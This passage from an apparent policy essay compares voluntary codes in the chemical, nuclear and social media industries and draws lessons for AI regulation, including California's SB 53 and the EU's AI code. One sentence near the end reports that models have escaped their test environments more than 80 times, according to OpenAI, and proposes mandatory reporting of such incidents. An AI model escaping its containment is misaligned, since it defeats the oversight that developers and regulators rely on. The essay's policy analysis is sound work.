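California's experience fits this account but does not prove it. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, which OpenAI had opposed, arguing that Congress should handle the subject. His stated objection was that the bill focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them, not that voluntary commitments were enough. He then commissioned an expert report, and SB 53 reflects its findings, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The veto delayed regulation by a year and eliminated some proposed safety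 tests, but the voluntary codes may have had little to do with Newsom's decision.

Public records can show what a company asked for, when it asked and how much it spent, but not why. OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 could reflect fear after losing control of its models, a wish to repair its reputation, or a plan to burden competitors, and its letters would read much the same in each case. Internal emails might reveal the reason, but outsiders rarely see them unless a court orders their release.

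The next Congress may provide a better test of companies' motives. OpenAI has said it wants federal law to require independent audits, incident reports and strong security. If Trahan's bill keeps those duties but lets stricter state laws stand, a company that mainly wants safety rules should still support it. A company that loses interest may have mainly wanted relief from state laws, although it could also object in good faith to the cost of following both federal and state rules.

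## What voluntary codes did in other industries

AI codes are too new, and have too few signatories, for anyone to estimate their effects with much confidence. Older industries offer better evidence. Economists have spent more than 25 years studying two American programmes to reduce toxic pollution. The effects of voluntary codes for nuclear power plants and social media platforms are harder to measure, but the histories of these codes show what strengthened or weakened them.

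The pollution studies rely on reports that American factories above a certain size have been legally required to file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. Factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members over many years, which nobody can yet do for AI developers.

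### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to join. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Companies had to reduce their waste, but they decided by how much and could have complied by using less office paper. They also assessed their own progress each year.

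*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

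Members started out polluting more than similar companies, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox looked at how companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. The study is good evidence that members did not improve faster, but weaker evidence that the programme made them worse.

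The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for self-selection by using conditions at a company's other factories, which should affect whether the company joins but not how much a particular factory pollutes. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join without directly changing emissions at its plant in Louisiana.

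The published version of their study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The method assumes, for example, that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it in Louisiana. That is questionable, since a company's environmental staff are there partly to share good practice.

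The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a reduction, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The larger estimate relies on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution leads companies to join but doesn't otherwise make their plants safer, while the smaller one may miss differences between companies that the data don't record.

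Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion at one company damages the reputation of all of them, while few people notice a slow solvent leak. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its programme. The industry benefits from this whether or not its plants became cleaner.

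### Adding outside certification

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the trade association responded to Lenox's findings by saying it had announced a new management system and outside verification. Independent certification became compulsory in 2005. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme "achieve its promise".

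Later studies don't support that optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with other companies, and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

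These results may be due to what the auditors check. According to the American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, auditors visit headquarters and factories to confirm that a company has a management system, and the company renews its certificate every three years. A company can still set easy goals even if its system for setting them is excellent.

The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions, relative to output, by 39% since 2017. Figures like this don't show whether Responsible Care caused the improvement.

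### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals. Its 33/50 programme aimed for national cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies set their own targets, as EPA's *The 33/50 Program* explains, and some promised to eliminate the chemicals altogether. About 1,300 companies joined. The EPA offered them publicity and certificates, with no penalty for dropping out. The country met the 50% goal a year early.

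Government auditors soon questioned how much of this was due to the programme. In 1994, when releases had fallen by 40%, GAO's *Toxic Substances* reported that 40% of the reduction had happened before the programme began and that companies outside the programme had made 26% of the reduction. Cuts made by participants during the programme therefore account for at most 60% of the reduction, or 34% if non-participants made all their cuts after the programme began.

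Economists have disagreed for years about how many of those cuts would have happened anyway. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found that participation significantly reduced releases, even after correcting for self-selection.

Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied companies in 19 industries up to 1995 and concluded that the decline in emissions was a trend independent of the program. In Innes and Sam's (2008) account of the disagreement, in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, the program's estimated benefit disappears after accounting for changes that affected all companies in a given year. That estimate had survived a correction for self-selection. Another study, described in Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*,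 left out two chemicals that an international treaty on the ozone layer already restricted and found that participants' emissions rose.

The next studies used data on individual factories, because a company counted as a participant even if only one of its factories took part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, examined 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined. Factories that made their own commitments did no better than those that didn't. But if a company's head office had told all its factories to cut their releases, this comparison would not show the effect.

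Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found instead that participating factories reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participating ones. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of the study also compared them with factories whose parent companies had never joined. That comparison would capture the effect of orders from head office, but also any other differences between companies that joined and companies that didn't. The programme may have had a modest effect, but it was surely smaller than the 50% reduction that the EPA could announce.

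Participants in the EPA's voluntary programme did at least change how they dealt with waste. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2018), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, followed about 12,000 plants until 2013. During the programme, participants adopted more methods for producing less waste and more methods for recycling or treating it. After it ended, only the higher rate of adopting recycling and treatment methods persisted, with a shift towards treatment. The EPA had wanted companies to prevent pollution, but it counted any reduction in releases equally towards the programme's goal.

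### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and all of them joined. An accident at any plant could turn the public against every other plant, so each company had a strong interest in how the others ran theirs.

INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work and can recognize shortcuts from experience at their own plants. INPO grades the plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public. A poor grade is embarrassing and can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments when setting them.

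If embarrassment and cost fail to change a member's behavior, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had shown the commission its assessment of a member twice by 2000, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, a political scientist they cite, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

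Safety did improve. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. But it is hard to estimate how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common problem in industries with few firms. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets later rewarded plants that ran without interruption. Any of these could have reduced shutdowns without INPO.

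### The EU's disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were the first to sign the EU's code of practice on disinformation, in October 2018. They promised to make political advertising more transparent, close fake accounts and help researchers, and they reported on their own progress. In 2020 the European Commission reviewed the code and found that companies applied it unevenly, lacked shared definitions and gave too little data for anyone to measure the results.

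A much more detailed version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Companies could choose which commitments to accept. The largest platforms had to report every six months, with figures for individual countries.

Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. That September, a study by the American company TrustLab compared six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain and found that disinformation was easiest to find on X. The study is weak evidence that the code worked, even though it covered the other five platforms. TrustLab took its measurements around the time X left, so the difference may well have existed while X was still a signatory, and Musk had also changed much else about the platform.

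By then the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, was starting to apply to the largest services. The law requires them to assess and reduce risks such as the manipulation of elections, whether or not they have signed a code. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, in part because X did not give the public proper access to information on advertising or give researchers access to data. X still had duties on both subjects under the Act after it left the code.

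In February 2025 the European Commission recognised the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective 1 July. Following the code now counts as a way to reduce risk, and independent auditors must check each year whether large platforms have kept the commitments they accepted.

Several companies cut back their commitments before this took effect and made the code easier to enforce. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube, and that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, found that large platforms had dropped nearly a third of the measures they accepted in 2022. Companies may have retreated because of the audits, hostility to fact-checking in Washington, or both.

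Studies of adherence to the code have mostly relied on the companies' reports and on experts' opinions of them. Platforms often report how many posts they labelled or removed, but that number can rise either because moderators work harder or because there is more disinformation to remove. No study appears to have isolated the code's effect on how much disinformation people see.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

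| | Measurable target | Outside check | Cost of breaking the code | Law in the background | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None for pollution | Certification of management systems from 2005 | Expulsion, but no cases by 2000 | General pollution and safety laws | No benefit for pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| 33/50 | Yes | Compulsory public data | None | Air pollution law and the ozone treaty | Disputed, probably modest |
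| INPO | Grades for each plant | Inspection by peers | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | A regulator that can close plants | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
| Disinformation code | Few before 2022 | Yearly audits from 2025 | None for leaving | Digital Services Act from 2023 | Unknown |

Nicole Darnall and a colleague, Sides, pooled nine studies of environmental programmes and found that participants performed disappointingly, partly because the goals were weak. "Specific and challenging goals result in a higher performance," Darnall said in EPOnline's *Study* (2008). AI developers could easily set specific goals, such as testing every model for a set number of weeks, but a goal like that tells companies what to do rather than what to achieve. Responsible Care did the same, and its members' pollution fell no faster as a result.

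Results are harder to count in AI because there is no standard unit comparable to a pound of arsenic. One possible measure is the number of times a model gets out of its test environment, which OpenAI has put at more than 80 for its own models. If a law required every developer to report such incidents, researchers could compare signatories with other companies. A target for reducing them would be riskier, because companies could meet it most easily by looking less hard for incidents.

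The record of Responsible Care's certificates is a warning for AI. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 also cover management systems, and the White House accord lets each company decide what its controls are for. INPO's inspectors instead judge how well people run the plant. AI developers could copy this method, but probably not INPO's use of engineers from other operators as inspectors. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so they lost little by letting each other inspect their plants. OpenAI would be foolish to give Google's engineers the same access. Specialist evaluators could do the inspections instead, if developers let them see as much as INPO's teams do.

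A threat to expel a company works only if the company values membership and believes the threat. The chemical association had expelled nobody for breaking the code by the time King and Lenox wrote, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far an association can punish its members. No comparable body can expel a developer from the White House accord, and a developer expelled from an industry forum could still sell its models. Insurance might eventually make membership financially valuable, as it does in nuclear power, especially if lawsuits like California's make developers eager for cover.

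Ohio's experience suggests that official attention can matter more than joining a voluntary programme. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest polluters to join one called Tox-Minus, and 44 accepted. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) found that the invited factories significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. They may have feared that the state would impose legal requirements if the programme failed. However, the state chose these factories because their emissions were high, and emissions that are unusually high in one year often fall afterwards anyway.

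Similarly, some studies of 33/50 found that companies were more likely to join, and to reduce their emissions as participants, if inspectors had visited them beforehand, according to Griffiths and colleagues. Direct financial incentives have had less effect than one might expect. Denmark gave energy-intensive companies an almost complete rebate on a carbon tax if they signed an agreement to save energy, and made them repay it if they broke the agreement. According to Resources, the savings were between 2% and 8%, and strong incentives did more to get companies to join than to change what each of them did.

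Developers in Europe now face a regulator that can fine them and keep a model off the market, so this condition is best met there. Companies also have less to gain from leaving the EU's AI code than they had from leaving the disinformation code, because the AI Act requires much the same things anyway. The Digital Services Act doesn't specifically require fact-checking, so Google could drop that promise without having to replace it. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois put some of the same pressure on developers, but their laws mostly enforce what companies write in their own frameworks, and no federal agency has the power over AI that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors.
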